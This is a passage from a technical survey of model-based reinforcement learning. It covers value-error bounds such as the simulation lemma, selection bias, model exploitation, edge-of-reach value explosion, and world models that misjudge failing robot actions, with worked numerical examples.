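Their remedy is an extra term in the policy network's training loss that rewards the network for choosing actions the planner was likely to choose. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and greatly reduced the overestimate on all four tasks. It more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on simulated humanoid locomotion. On seven other tasks, it improved the average only slightly, and most of that gain came from the tasks with simulated dogs.

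The researchers also trained a policy network to imitate the planner, without using the critic's values. On the two tasks they tried, it did almost as well as the full method. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping the policy network and the planner close together. LOOP also keeps them close, but by restricting the planner, which Lin and colleagues argue limits exploration.

Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control (BMPC), which Wang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, also trains the policy network to imitate the planner. It periodically replans from stored states so that the network has up-to-date actions to imitate. Spieler and Behnke tested both methods with and without the planner, with three training runs per task. The averages below leave out one humanoid task, Reach, because its very large scores would dominate them.

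| Tasks | TD-MPC2, policy network | TD-MPC2, planner | BMPC, policy network | BMPC, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite, score | 367 | 657 | 706 | 711 |
| HumanoidBench, score | 34 | 150 | 187 | 289 |
| Meta-World, success rate | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.58 |

BMPC almost closes the gap on the Control Suite and narrows it in relative terms on the humanoid tasks. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, BMPC's policy network does better without the planner, so planning does not always improve a good policy.

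### Overestimation and underestimation

Spieler and Behnke repeated Lin and colleagues' measurement of value error on a simulated running dog and got a different result. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated values early in training but underestimated them by the end, and the error was smaller than in the earlier tests.

The two results are compatible. Policy mismatch explains why the critic lacks data about some actions, but without that data the critic can err in either direction. It can overestimate poor actions that the planner avoids and underestimate good behaviour that neither the planner nor the policy network has found.

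Another experiment by Spieler and Behnke supports this explanation. They used BMPC's stronger policy to control the dog and had TD-MPC2's critics estimate that policy's returns. A critic trained without the planner gave nearly the same low estimate for every episode. One trained with the planner also underestimated the returns, but by much less, probably because the planner's random sampling had explored more good actions. The tasks differed from those of Lin and colleagues, so the experiments do not show which kind of error is more common.

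Overestimating the terminal value can draw the planner towards bad states, while underestimating it can keep the planner away from good ones. On the running dog, disagreement between BMPC's five critics was a useful warning of poor performance and value error. When the planner chose the actions, this disagreement had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the episode's return and 0.68 with the size of the value error.

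Dream-MPC subtracts a penalty for this disagreement from the score of each plan. It also replaces random search with gradient ascent. The policy network proposes five action sequences, and Dream-MPC takes one gradient step on each. This reduces model predictions per decision from 9,216 to 15. The time per decision hardly changes, because random search evaluates its samples in parallel on a graphics processor.

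Dream-MPC scored 20.5% higher than BMPC on average over 24 tasks when it started from BMPC's policy network. When it started from TD-MPC2's weaker network, it did better than the network alone but usually worse than random search, because five proposals from a poor policy give it few good options.

The mismatch also complicates checking the critic's estimate against the return that follows. Suppose the critic predicts 50, the planner achieves 50, and the policy network alone achieves 20. A test with the planner running would show no error, even though the critic overestimates the policy network's return by 30. An engineer therefore must test with the policy network to check the critic, and with the planner to check the controller that will be used.

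## Bounding the value error that a wrong model causes

A critic can match the dynamics model perfectly and still be wrong about the real system. For example, when the model had b = 1.2 instead of 1, the real cost was 44% above the predicted one. The maximum size of this gap depends on the model's one-step error, the discount factor and whether the controlled system amplifies deviations.

### The simulation lemma

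Fix a policy, and let V be its value function in the real system and V̂ its value function in the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). Let ε_r be the largest error in the predicted reward over all states, and ε_m the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in their work on exploration, is the bound

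|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + γε_m/(1−γ)²

To prove it, subtract the model's Bellman equation from the real one. The difference has three parts:

1. The error in the current reward is at most ε_r.
2. The model averages over the wrong next states. At worst, it moves a share ε_m of the probability from a state with the highest possible value to one with value zero, which changes the discounted average by γε_m/(1−γ).
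3. The model also uses V̂ instead of V at the next state. If D is the largest value error in any state, this adds at most γD.

Together these give D ≤ ε_r + γε_m/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice in the lemma's second term because one wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the model can make such an error at every step.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are exact and ε_m is 0.01 (a summed difference of 0.02 between the two distributions). The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01/0.01² = 99. Values cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes almost none of the possible errors.

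When the rewards are exact, the value error also has an exact formula, given in Jamieson's lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning. Each state contributes a difference, the average real value of the real next states minus that of the predicted ones. The value error is γ times the expected discounted sum of these differences along a rollout in the model. A wrong prediction therefore adds nothing if the predicted state has the same value as the real one, as when the scalar model predicts 2 instead of −2. The formula requires the real value function, so it cannot replace the bound in practice.

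### Why the old bound is too large

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the standard proof counts some errors more than once. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the proof adds 1% of the total every time, even though some of that probability was already misplaced. After 200 steps, it has counted 200% of the probability as misplaced.

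Their proof instead tracks the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the state's two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so it is 1 if the distributions are identical. Both systems start in the same state, so the overlap is 1 at first. Each step keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_m of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_m)ᵗ.

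| Step | Misplaced probability, old proof | Misplaced probability, overlap proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% |
| 200 | 200% | 87% |
| 300 | 300% | 95% |

Within the overlap, the two rewards differ by at most ε_r. Outside it they differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at step t can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−ε_r)(1−ε_m)ᵗ, and the discounted sum of these differences is

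|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_r)/(1 − γ(1−ε_m))

In the example, this is 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 49.75, about half the old bound.

No smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while standing and 0 after a fall, and cannot get up. It has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the model omits falls. With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100, while the real value is 50.25. The difference, 49.75, exactly equals the bound. Lobel and Parr use the same two-state example with the roles of model and reality reversed. The chance of falling acts like an additional discount, because the real robot has the same value as a robot that never falls with γ = 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

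The improvement matters mainly when the model error is large. With ε_m = 0.0001, the old bound is 0.99 and the new one is 0.98. To guarantee a value error of at most 10 at γ = 0.99, the designer still needs a total variation distance of about 0.0011 or less in every state.

### The loss from acting on the model

Both bounds compare one policy in two systems. A designer also needs to know how much reward is lost by running π̂, the policy that is best in the model, instead of π*, the policy that is best in reality. The loss splits into three differences:

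- the real value of π* minus its value in the model,
- the model's value of π* minus the model's value of π̂, which is never positive because π̂ is best in the model,
- the model's value of π̂ minus its real value.

The first and third are each at most the value bound, so the loss is at most twice that bound. In the example, this limit on the loss is 99.5 out of 100. The factor of 2 in the bound for planners with a terminal value arises the same way.

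A loss close to this limit is possible. Suppose a machine can run in one of two modes. Mode A actually earns 1 per step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of a permanent breakdown with no further reward. Mode B actually earns 0.02 per step forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance per step of a permanent rise to 1. Under the model, A is worth 50.3 and B is worth 50.8, so the controller chooses B and earns a discounted total of 2 instead of the 100 it would have earned with A.

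These results use the largest error in any state, which nobody can measure from a finite data set. Talvitie adapts earlier work by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell to give a bound that uses the average one-step error over the states the policy visits in the real system. Errors early in a run count more because they affect more of the later rewards. An engineer can estimate this average from recorded runs, but the estimate applies only to the policy that produced them.

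### Deterministic systems and Lipschitz bounds

Total variation distance can't distinguish small errors from large ones in a deterministic system with a continuous state. If a robot moves to position 1.000 and the model predicts 1.001, the two distributions put all their probability on different points, so the distance is 1. It would also be 1 if the model predicted 500. With exact rewards and γ = 0.99, the tight bound on the value error is then 99 for any prediction error, however small, because only the first reward is certain to match.

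Adding a little noise does not solve the problem. Suppose the next position follows a normal distribution and the model's mean is off by 0.001. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variation distance is about 0.004 and the tight bound is 28. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the distance is about 0.04 and the bound rises to 80, although the second system is easier to predict.

A better measure for such systems is the distance between the predicted and real states. Timor and colleagues use it to extend a 2018 bound by Asadi, Misra and Littman to models with learned rewards. Their bound assumes that the dynamics, reward and policy are Lipschitz, which means that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. If the state and action change by a total distance d, the next state changes by at most L_f d and the reward by at most L_r d. If only the state changes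 by d, the policy's action changes by at most L_π d.

Let ε_d be the model's largest one-step error, measured as a distance. If the real and predicted states are d apart, they are at most Gd + ε_d apart one step later, where the growth factor G = L_f(1 + L_π) includes the difference in the policy's actions. As for models that limit how much each step stretches distances, the distance after t steps is then at most ε_d(1 + G + … + Gᵗ⁻¹). Multiplying it by L_r(1 + L_π) bounds the effect on the reward, and the discounted sum gives

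|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + γL_r(1+L_π)ε_d / [(1−γ)(1−γG)]

The sum is finite only if γG is less than 1. With exact rewards, γ = 0.99, ε_d = 0.001 and L_r(1 + L_π) = 1, the growth factor has a large effect:

| Growth factor G | Bound on value error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 9.9 |
| 1.01 | 990 |
| 1.02 | none, since γG = 1.0098 |

With a growth factor of 1.02, the value error can still be finite even though the proof gives no finite bound. After 100 steps, the states are at most 0.31 apart, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value error cannot exceed 100. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where γG is 1 or more.

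The condition can also fail for a well-controlled system. In the scalar example x′ = 2x + u with u = −1.62x, L_f is 2 and L_π is 1.62, so G is 5.2 and the bound requires γ below 0.19. Yet the controlled system shrinks every deviation to 0.38 of its size at each step. G is large because the proof treats the policy's response as adding to the deviation's growth, whereas this policy cancels most of that growth. The same derivation works with the controlled system's factor of 0.38, but a designer can know that factor only by knowing how the real system responds to the policy.

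Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 combinations of a system, a policy and a deliberately altered model, all with deterministic dynamics, and it held in every case. The median ratio of the bound to the real error was 29 for linear systems with quadratic rewards and 286 for artificial systems built to satisfy the assumptions. But in one case the real error reached 99.95% of the bound, so a designer who divided the bound by a typical ratio could underestimate the error.

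Talvitie's method of training the reward function on the model's own rollouts is based on a bound that compares rewards instead of states. If the system is deterministic and the actions do not depend on the state, the value error is at most the average discounted sum of the differences between the model's reward and the real reward at each step. A wrongly predicted state then adds no error if the reward predicted for it is right.

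### An actuator weaker than the model assumes

The scalar example shows what a wrong model can do when costs have no upper limit, which the simulation lemma does not cover. Suppose the model has b = 1, but the motor has worn down and the real value is 0.6:

| | Model | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | x′ = 2x + u | x′ = 2x + 0.6u |
| Next state under u = −1.62x | 0.38x | 1.03x |
| Total cost, undiscounted | 4.24x² | infinite |
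| Total cost, γ = 0.9 | 4.2x² | 77x² |

The controller pushes in the right direction but not hard enough. The real deviation grows by about 3% per step, doubling every 24 steps, while the model predicts that it will almost vanish within a few steps. The motor is still strong enough to stabilise the system. The optimal controller for the correct b, u = −2.59x, does so at a cost of 9.6x².

With discounting, the real cost is finite, at 77, or about 18 times the predicted cost. An engineer who saw only that figure might conclude that the controller performed poorly but was stable. The fault is clearer from the next state. From x = 1, the model predicts 0.38 but the real system moves to 1.03, so comparing one prediction with one measurement reveals the fault long before the deviation has grown much.

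The policy u = −1.62x is optimal in the model without discounting. Optimising for γ = 0.9 gives the slightly weaker u = −1.58x. On the real system, the deviation under this weaker policy grows by 5% per step and the discounted cost is about 1,900x². This is 25 times the cost under u = −1.62x, although the controllers differ by only 2%, because the system is near the edge of stability.

### When small errors cost little

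Designing a controller as if the fitted model were exact is known as certainty equivalence. For smaller errors in b, it works much better than the bounds above suggest. The table keeps the controller designed for b = 1 and varies the real b, without discounting:

| Real b | Lowest possible cost | Cost of the controller designed for b = 1 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24x² | 4.24x² | 0% |
| 0.95 | 4.57x² | 4.60x² | 0.8% |
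| 0.9 | 4.95x² | 5.14x² | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.95x² | 7.20x² | 21% |
| 0.7 | 7.40x² | 14.6x² | 97% |
| 0.6 | 9.62x² | infinite | |

A 5% error in b raises the cost by less than 1%. The best controller minimizes the cost, so a small deviation from it barely changes the cost. For small errors, the excess cost grows roughly with the square of the error. For larger errors it grows faster, and the system is unstable when b is below 0.618.

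The controller can be nearly optimal even when its predicted cost is clearly wrong. At b = 0.9, its actual cost is 3.7% above the optimum but 21% above the model's prediction.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved the quadratic relationship for linear systems with any number of variables, known quadratic costs and random disturbances. If the errors in the two dynamics matrices are each at most ε, the average cost per step exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε². Estimation errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth and the excess cost to a hundredth. They also extended the result to systems whose state the controller can't fully measure.

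The result holds only when the model error is below a threshold, which can be tiny. For the scalar example, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues requires an error below about 0.00004, while the controller remains stable until the error in b reaches 0.38. Part of this difference arises because they chose simple constants over sharp ones. The constant grows as the system under optimal control gets closer to instability, so the guarantee is weakest for systems that are hard to control.

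For larger errors, Dean and colleagues offer a robust controller that accounts for the model's uncertainty during design. Its guaranteed excess cost is proportional to ε, rather than ε² as with certainty equivalence, so it is worse when the model is very accurate. But the guarantee holds for larger errors, and their experiments showed the same trade-off. A designer with little data therefore has good reason to prefer the robust controller and to switch to certainty equivalence only once the estimates are precise.

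These results do not automatically apply to a neural network model or a nonlinear robot, because the proof relies on the optimal linear controller changing smoothly with the model. When a robot's foot touches the ground, for example, a small model error can change which action is best, and the excess cost can jump.

### How much data a long horizon needs

The simulation lemma also indicates how the need for data grows with the effective horizon. The value error is at most about ε_m/(1−γ)², and ε_m typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples n. To keep the bound constant, n must therefore grow with the fourth power of the effective horizon. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times longer, which requires 10,000 times as much data. The largest possible value also becomes ten times larger, so keeping the bound at a fixed percentage of that value requires only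 100 times as much data.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, make this precise for systems with a finite number of states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, known to the planner, and n samples of every action in every state, the loss from planning in the estimated model is at most

2/(1−γ)² × √( log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

with probability 1 − δ. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and Π the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. Take ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99 and 95% confidence. There are at most 1,024 policies, and guaranteeing a loss below 10 out of 100 takes about 27 million samples of each action in each state.

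In practice, far less data is usually enough. In experiments on random systems of the same size, Jiang and colleagues used at most 500 transitions in total, about 25 for each state-action pair, and average losses stayed in single digits. The fourth power comes from an upper bound, so the data required may grow more slowly with the horizon.

Neural network models have no such formula, but a designer can measure how their error falls as the data set grows. In a small artificial control problem, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward model's squared error by 89% but the dynamics model's by only 22%. At that rate, halving the squared dynamics error would take more than 500 times as much data. The rates depend on the network and the task, but predicting a whole state is generally harder than predicting a single reward.

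### Planning with a shorter horizon

If a long horizon needs more data than the designer has, planning with a smaller discount factor can produce a better policy. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor that defines the task, γ_task, from the one that the planner uses, γ. Write h_task and h for the two effective horizons. The loss is then at most

(h_task − h) + 2h² × √( log(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n )

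The first term is the most the planner can lose by undervaluing later rewards, and the second is the loss from model error. If Π stayed constant, the bound would be lowest at a horizon proportional to √n, so four times as much data would double that horizon.

Π grows with γ, which is a second reason to plan with a smaller γ. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so only one policy can be optimal if the rewards are known and there are no ties. Jiang and colleagues prove that when γ is close to 1, almost any policy can be optimal for some transition probabilities. A planner with a long horizon therefore chooses among more policies, and with little data it is more likely to pick one that fits chance patterns in the sample. They compare this to overfitting in statistics. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number of candidate policies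 appears to grow gradually with γ, so adjusting γ gives fine control over overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random systems with γ_task = 0.99 and data sets of 5 to 50 short runs. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99 for every data set size, and it rose with more data. They saw the same pattern in a planner that had an exact simulator but could use only a limited number of simulated runs. An intermediate planning depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

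To choose γ without knowing the real system, they split the recorded transitions into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them, and scored the resulting policy, using γ_task, in a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and chose the γ with the highest average score. This came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. The scores can be misleading when the third part is small, because a model fitted to a few transitions can make the system look less random than it is.

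Prior knowledge has a similar effect to additional data. According to *POMRL* (2022), giving more weight to a correct prior estimate of the transition probabilities reduces the loss and lengthens the best horizon. A single horizon may be a poor compromise if the model is accurate only in some regions. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore proposes learning the accumulated model error around each state and setting the planning horizon there accordingly, which made policy learning more efficient than fixed model-based and model-free baselines. However, *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a handful of states can make a very long horizon necessary for optimal behaviour.

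A small γ can leave a system unstable even when the model is exact, and model error adds to the danger. For the worn motor, lowering γ to 0.5 changes the planned control to u = −1.28x and raises the growth of the real deviation from 3% to 23% per step. Jiang and colleagues measured average reward in systems with ten states and bounded rewards, where no deviation can grow without limit. Before shortening the horizon on a physical machine, a designer should check that the controller still stabilises the system for every b consistent with the data.

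## How optimisation turns model error into unsafe behaviour

A dynamics model can be right on average and still mislead the controller. The controller compares many actions or policies and picks the one with the highest predicted value. An action is more likely to be picked if the model overestimates its value, so the chosen action usually turns out worse than predicted.

### Selection bias

Suppose a controller estimates the values of 100 actions that are all truly worth 10, then picks the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for an action picked at random is right on average, but the highest of the 100 estimates averages about 12.5, so the controller overestimates the value of its chosen action by about 2.5 on average.

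Searching more actions increases this gap slowly, from 1.5 for 10 actions to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors doubles the gap.

The bias does no harm in this example because all the actions are equally good, but it does when the model is more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 50 familiar actions are each worth 10, with typical errors of 0.2, and 50 unfamiliar ones are each worth 8, with typical errors of 2. The best familiar action appears to be worth about 10.4 and the best unfamiliar one about 12.5. The controller picks an unfamiliar action more than 99% of the time and gets 8 instead of 10. Testing the model on randomly chosen actions would give an average error of zero, so the test has to use the actions the controller selects.

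Picking the highest of several value estimates biases the result upward, and this bias can accumulate when a critic's training targets are computed from its own estimates. If the bias adds 0.1 to every target and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the learned values end up 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10 too high.

In practice, model errors are rarely independent, because a model that is wrong about one action tends to be wrong about similar ones. A hundred similar actions therefore give the controller fewer than a hundred independent chances to find a large error. But a shared error can make a whole region of bad actions look good, and an optimiser that improves its plan step by step can move into that region.

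### Underestimated safety costs

The bias is reversed for safety costs. The controller selects for low predicted cost, so it tends to choose the action whose danger the model underestimates most.

Suppose 100 actions all have a true safety cost of 3, the limit is 1, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. Each action has a 2.3% chance of appearing to meet the limit, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A controller that rejects every action with a predicted cost above the limit would therefore usually still execute an action that breaks the limit.

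The reward often makes this worse, because faster and more forceful actions tend to be both more rewarding and more dangerous. The controller chooses the most rewarding action that appears safe, which is often close to the safety limit, where a small underestimate of the danger is enough to cause a violation.

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes an underestimated safety cost from a hazard that the designer left out of the safety cost. A more accurate model can correct only the underestimate.

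### Data with few failures

Estimates of danger are often poor because the training data contain few failures. Suppose a robot has walked for 1,000 time steps without falling. The model that best fits this record gives falling a probability of zero. But if falls are independent, the record is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 0.3% chance of falling at each step, which is about one fall every seven seconds at fifty steps a second.

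Collecting the missing data is itself dangerous. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, point out that a robot has to experience collisions in training to learn to avoid them. Using a better controller to collect the data also produces fewer examples of failure.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether released robot world models recognise failing actions. They took recordings of successful tasks by a simulated robot arm and altered the actions, for instance so that the gripper opened too early. They ran the altered actions in the simulator to see which failed. They counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success, and a model trained further on the official data gave such a value for about 80% of 484 failures. Its values for successful actions were only 0.003 higher on average,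 so they could not be used to distinguish successes from failures.

They argue that this happens because the recordings usually show only one action in each situation. If every recording that starts with a cup on the table ends with the cup on the shelf, the model can predict the ending from the first image and ignore the action. A model that does this will predict similar recordings accurately, but it will not have learned what a different action would do.

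To correct this, Xu and colleagues added the altered actions and their real outcomes to the training data. The share of failures that the model scored as successes fell from 80% to an average of 38% over four training runs. With the same number of failures per task, the gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 when the failures came from altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 when they came from the robot's own policy.

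They repeated the test on a physical Franka arm that picked up and placed a cup. A model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted images closer to success than to failure for 27 of 30 failing action sequences. Training on executed failures reduced this to 10 of 30.

The correction also raised the rate of false alarms on successful actions from 31% to 38% in the simulated test with 484 failures. On another set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of successes. A low rate of false successes is therefore not enough to show that a model recognises danger.

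Other tests have found the same tendency. In a *MiraBench* (2026) example, a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a video of a clean lift. The paper attributes this to a "success prior" learned from mostly successful recordings. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual success rates for four robot policies and finds that its baseline world model predicts task completion after failed grasps. According to the paper's fitted line, the model overestimates the success rates of weaker policies more. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time appears to succeed 18% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 91% of the time.

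A model can also miss the point where a policy starts to fail. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), moving a basket made a policy's success rate collapse in the reference environment, but a world model kept predicting high success.

### Model exploitation and the ranking of policies

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, give the usual definition of model exploitation as a bound on overestimation:

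real return ≥ predicted return − C

C is the largest amount by which the model can overestimate a policy's return. A large C does not always change the controller's choice. If the model overestimates every policy's return by exactly 5, for example, the controller still chooses the best policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by ranking. Let J(π) be the real value of a policy, averaged over starting states, and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

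J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In words, π is better in reality but π′ is better in the model.

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever three conditions hold. First, the set of policies must contain some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. Second, at least two policies must differ in value under the model, and at least two must differ in value under the real system. Third, the ranking of policies by value under the model must differ from the ranking under the real system.

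Part of this follows from the definition, since two different rankings may already contain a reversed pair. The theorem rules out the other case, in which the rankings differ only because two policies have equal value in one system but not in the other. The proof is based on how each value changes when the action probabilities change slightly. If some small change raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the rich set, the two rankings must be identical.

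Restricting the controller to good policies does not avoid the problem. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, and to the set of almost deterministic policies. Restricting the controller to a finite list of policies can avoid reversals in some tasks, but the paper gives no general condition that guarantees this.

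The definition copies an earlier one for reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward the designer wrote but badly on the one they intended. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. For any reversed pair, some wrong reward function would make the controller prefer the same worse policy in the real system. A controller with a wrong model can therefore choose the worse policy even when its reward is correct.

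An error in the reward can cause behaviour that no error in the dynamics can. For example, if the reward depends only on the action taken, rewarding the wrong action makes the controller choose it. An error in the dynamics cannot have this effect, because the next state does not affect the reward.

### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also asks when the model cannot reverse two policies by more than a tolerance ε in both systems. It assumes exact rewards between 0 and 1. Write δ for the largest total variation distance between predicted and real next states, and h for the effective horizon. The tight version of the simulation lemma limits the value error of any policy to

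B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ)

To reverse two policies by more than ε in both systems, the model's errors on the two must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, this is ½(2 + √400) = 11 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.91. The value error at that horizon is at most 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which equals the tolerance. A horizon of 100 steps with the same tolerance would need a model error of about 0.0001. H is roughly √(ε/δ), or slightly more, so a horizon ten times longer needs a model about a hundred times more accurate.

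A horizon can be "safe" in this sense and still allow accidents. Suppose a robot takes fifty steps a second and earns a reward of 1 per step until it falls. At γ = 0.91, a fall that is certain to happen 30 steps (0.6 seconds) from now reduces the discounted reward by only 0.63, which is within the tolerance of 1.

The results cover only systems with a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robots unless the designer divides their states into cells. The safe horizon is also based on the worst case. The paper tests it on two exploitable models of a three-state system with γ = 0.9. With a model error of 0.81, the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.8. With an error of 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35, against a bound of 8.5. The more accurate model allowed the larger reversal, so the size of the error alone does not predict the harm.

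The theorem proves that reversed pairs exist, but it does not establish how often an optimiser ends up with one or how much it typically loses. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on only one task, a simulated two-link pendulum, using three training runs with ten test episodes each. They found little difference, and they think that short plans and replanning at every step kept the controller from exploiting the model.

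### Exploding values with an exact model

If model error were the only problem, an exact model would solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. They took MOBILE, a leading method that trains on short rollouts, and replaced its learned model with the simulator that had produced the data. The scores below are averages over six training runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

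| Simulated robot | Source of the recordings | Score with learned model | Score with exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Partly trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Hopper | Partly trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | Partly trained policy and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker | Partly trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker | Partly trained policy and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The cause is the last state of each rollout. The critic bootstraps from its estimate of this state's value, but the rollout never updates that estimate because it contains no transition that starts there. This does no harm if other rollouts reach the same state at an earlier step. But some states are so far from the recorded data that a rollout can reach them only on its last step, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

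The critic's estimate at an edge-of-reach state can be arbitrarily wrong, and no training target corrects it. Bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. The policy then learns to move towards the overestimated states, which brings more of them into the training data. Because one network represents all the values, raising the estimate for one state can also raise the estimates for edge-of-reach states, which raises the next round of targets.

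On one walker data set, the values passed ten billion. Exaggerated rewards cannot explain this, because the model's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the real ones. Rewards of that size give a value of at most about 400 if they continue forever, whereas a value of ten billion would require rewards of about 100 million per step.

The researchers confirmed the explanation in a small test where a point moves on a plane. The dynamics were exact, but the rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the task's full 30. The policy improved at first, then began heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward, while the value estimates grew without limit. When the researchers supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

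MOBILE works with a learned model because it subtracts a penalty where the model is uncertain. The model is usually most uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so the penalty keeps the policy away from them by accident. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears. Improving the model without changing the critic's training can therefore make the controller worse. Disagreement among several critics is a more direct warning sign of edge-of-reach states, and it was much higher there in the test on the plane.

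Sims and colleagues chose benchmarks on which learned models are very accurate, so their results do not show that model error is harmless elsewhere. They also studied only offline learning, where the controller cannot correct an overestimate by acting on it and seeing what happens.

### From missing data to a collision

An invented example shows how these problems can combine. A delivery vehicle has to reach a wall quickly and stop before touching it. It brakes at 5 m/s² below 3 m/s, but above that speed its tyres slip and it brakes at only 2 m/s². All the recorded runs stay below 3 m/s.

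| Stage | What happens | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No run includes fast braking or a collision | The recorded speeds end at 3 m/s |
| Model | It predicts braking at 5 m/s² at every speed | Ensemble members may disagree above 3 m/s, though the error on held-out recordings is small |
| Value function | It gives a fast approach a high value and no safety cost | The predicted return is higher than in any recorded run |
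| Planner | It drives at 4 m/s and brakes 1.8 m from the wall, with a predicted stopping distance of 1.6 m | The chosen speed is outside the data |
| Execution | The vehicle hits the wall at 2.9 m/s | After 0.1 s of braking, the speed is 3.8 m/s instead of the predicted 3.5 |

The real stopping distance from 4 metres per second is 2.65 metres, so the collision is unavoidable when braking begins. By the time the speed measurement reveals the error, the vehicle is 1.4 metres from the wall and needs 2.3 metres to stop. A monitor that only compares predictions with measurements would raise a correct alarm too late. The controller has to respond to one of the earlier signs, but disagreement within the ensemble may not be among them if all its members extrapolate in the same way.

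*Towards Safe World Models* traces a similar chain and attributes the failure to the earliest stage where something goes wrong, in this case the data. If the ensemble members had disagreed and the planner had ignored their disagreement, the planner would also have been at fault. The survey presents such chains as possibilities, not as reconstructions of real accidents.

### Evidence from robots

Published evidence from robots supports parts of this chain. In the Franka experiment, the model made a wrong prediction on real hardware, but the researchers chose the failing actions, so no optimiser was exploiting the model.

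Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, come closer to showing how optimisation turns model error into unsafe behaviour. They trained a dynamics model on recordings of an expert policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and then trained new walking policies entirely inside the model. With little or no penalty for uncertainty, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside the model the robot often collided with things or failed to walk.

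*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines the warning signs in RWM-U, a released model for the same robot. After 100 predicted steps, disagreement between the model's five output networks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the real error, so it was a good indicator of which rollouts were less accurate. However, it greatly understated the size of the errors. An interval of one standard deviation should contain 68% of outcomes, but it contained 4.6%. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have to be about 17 times wider to contain 68%.

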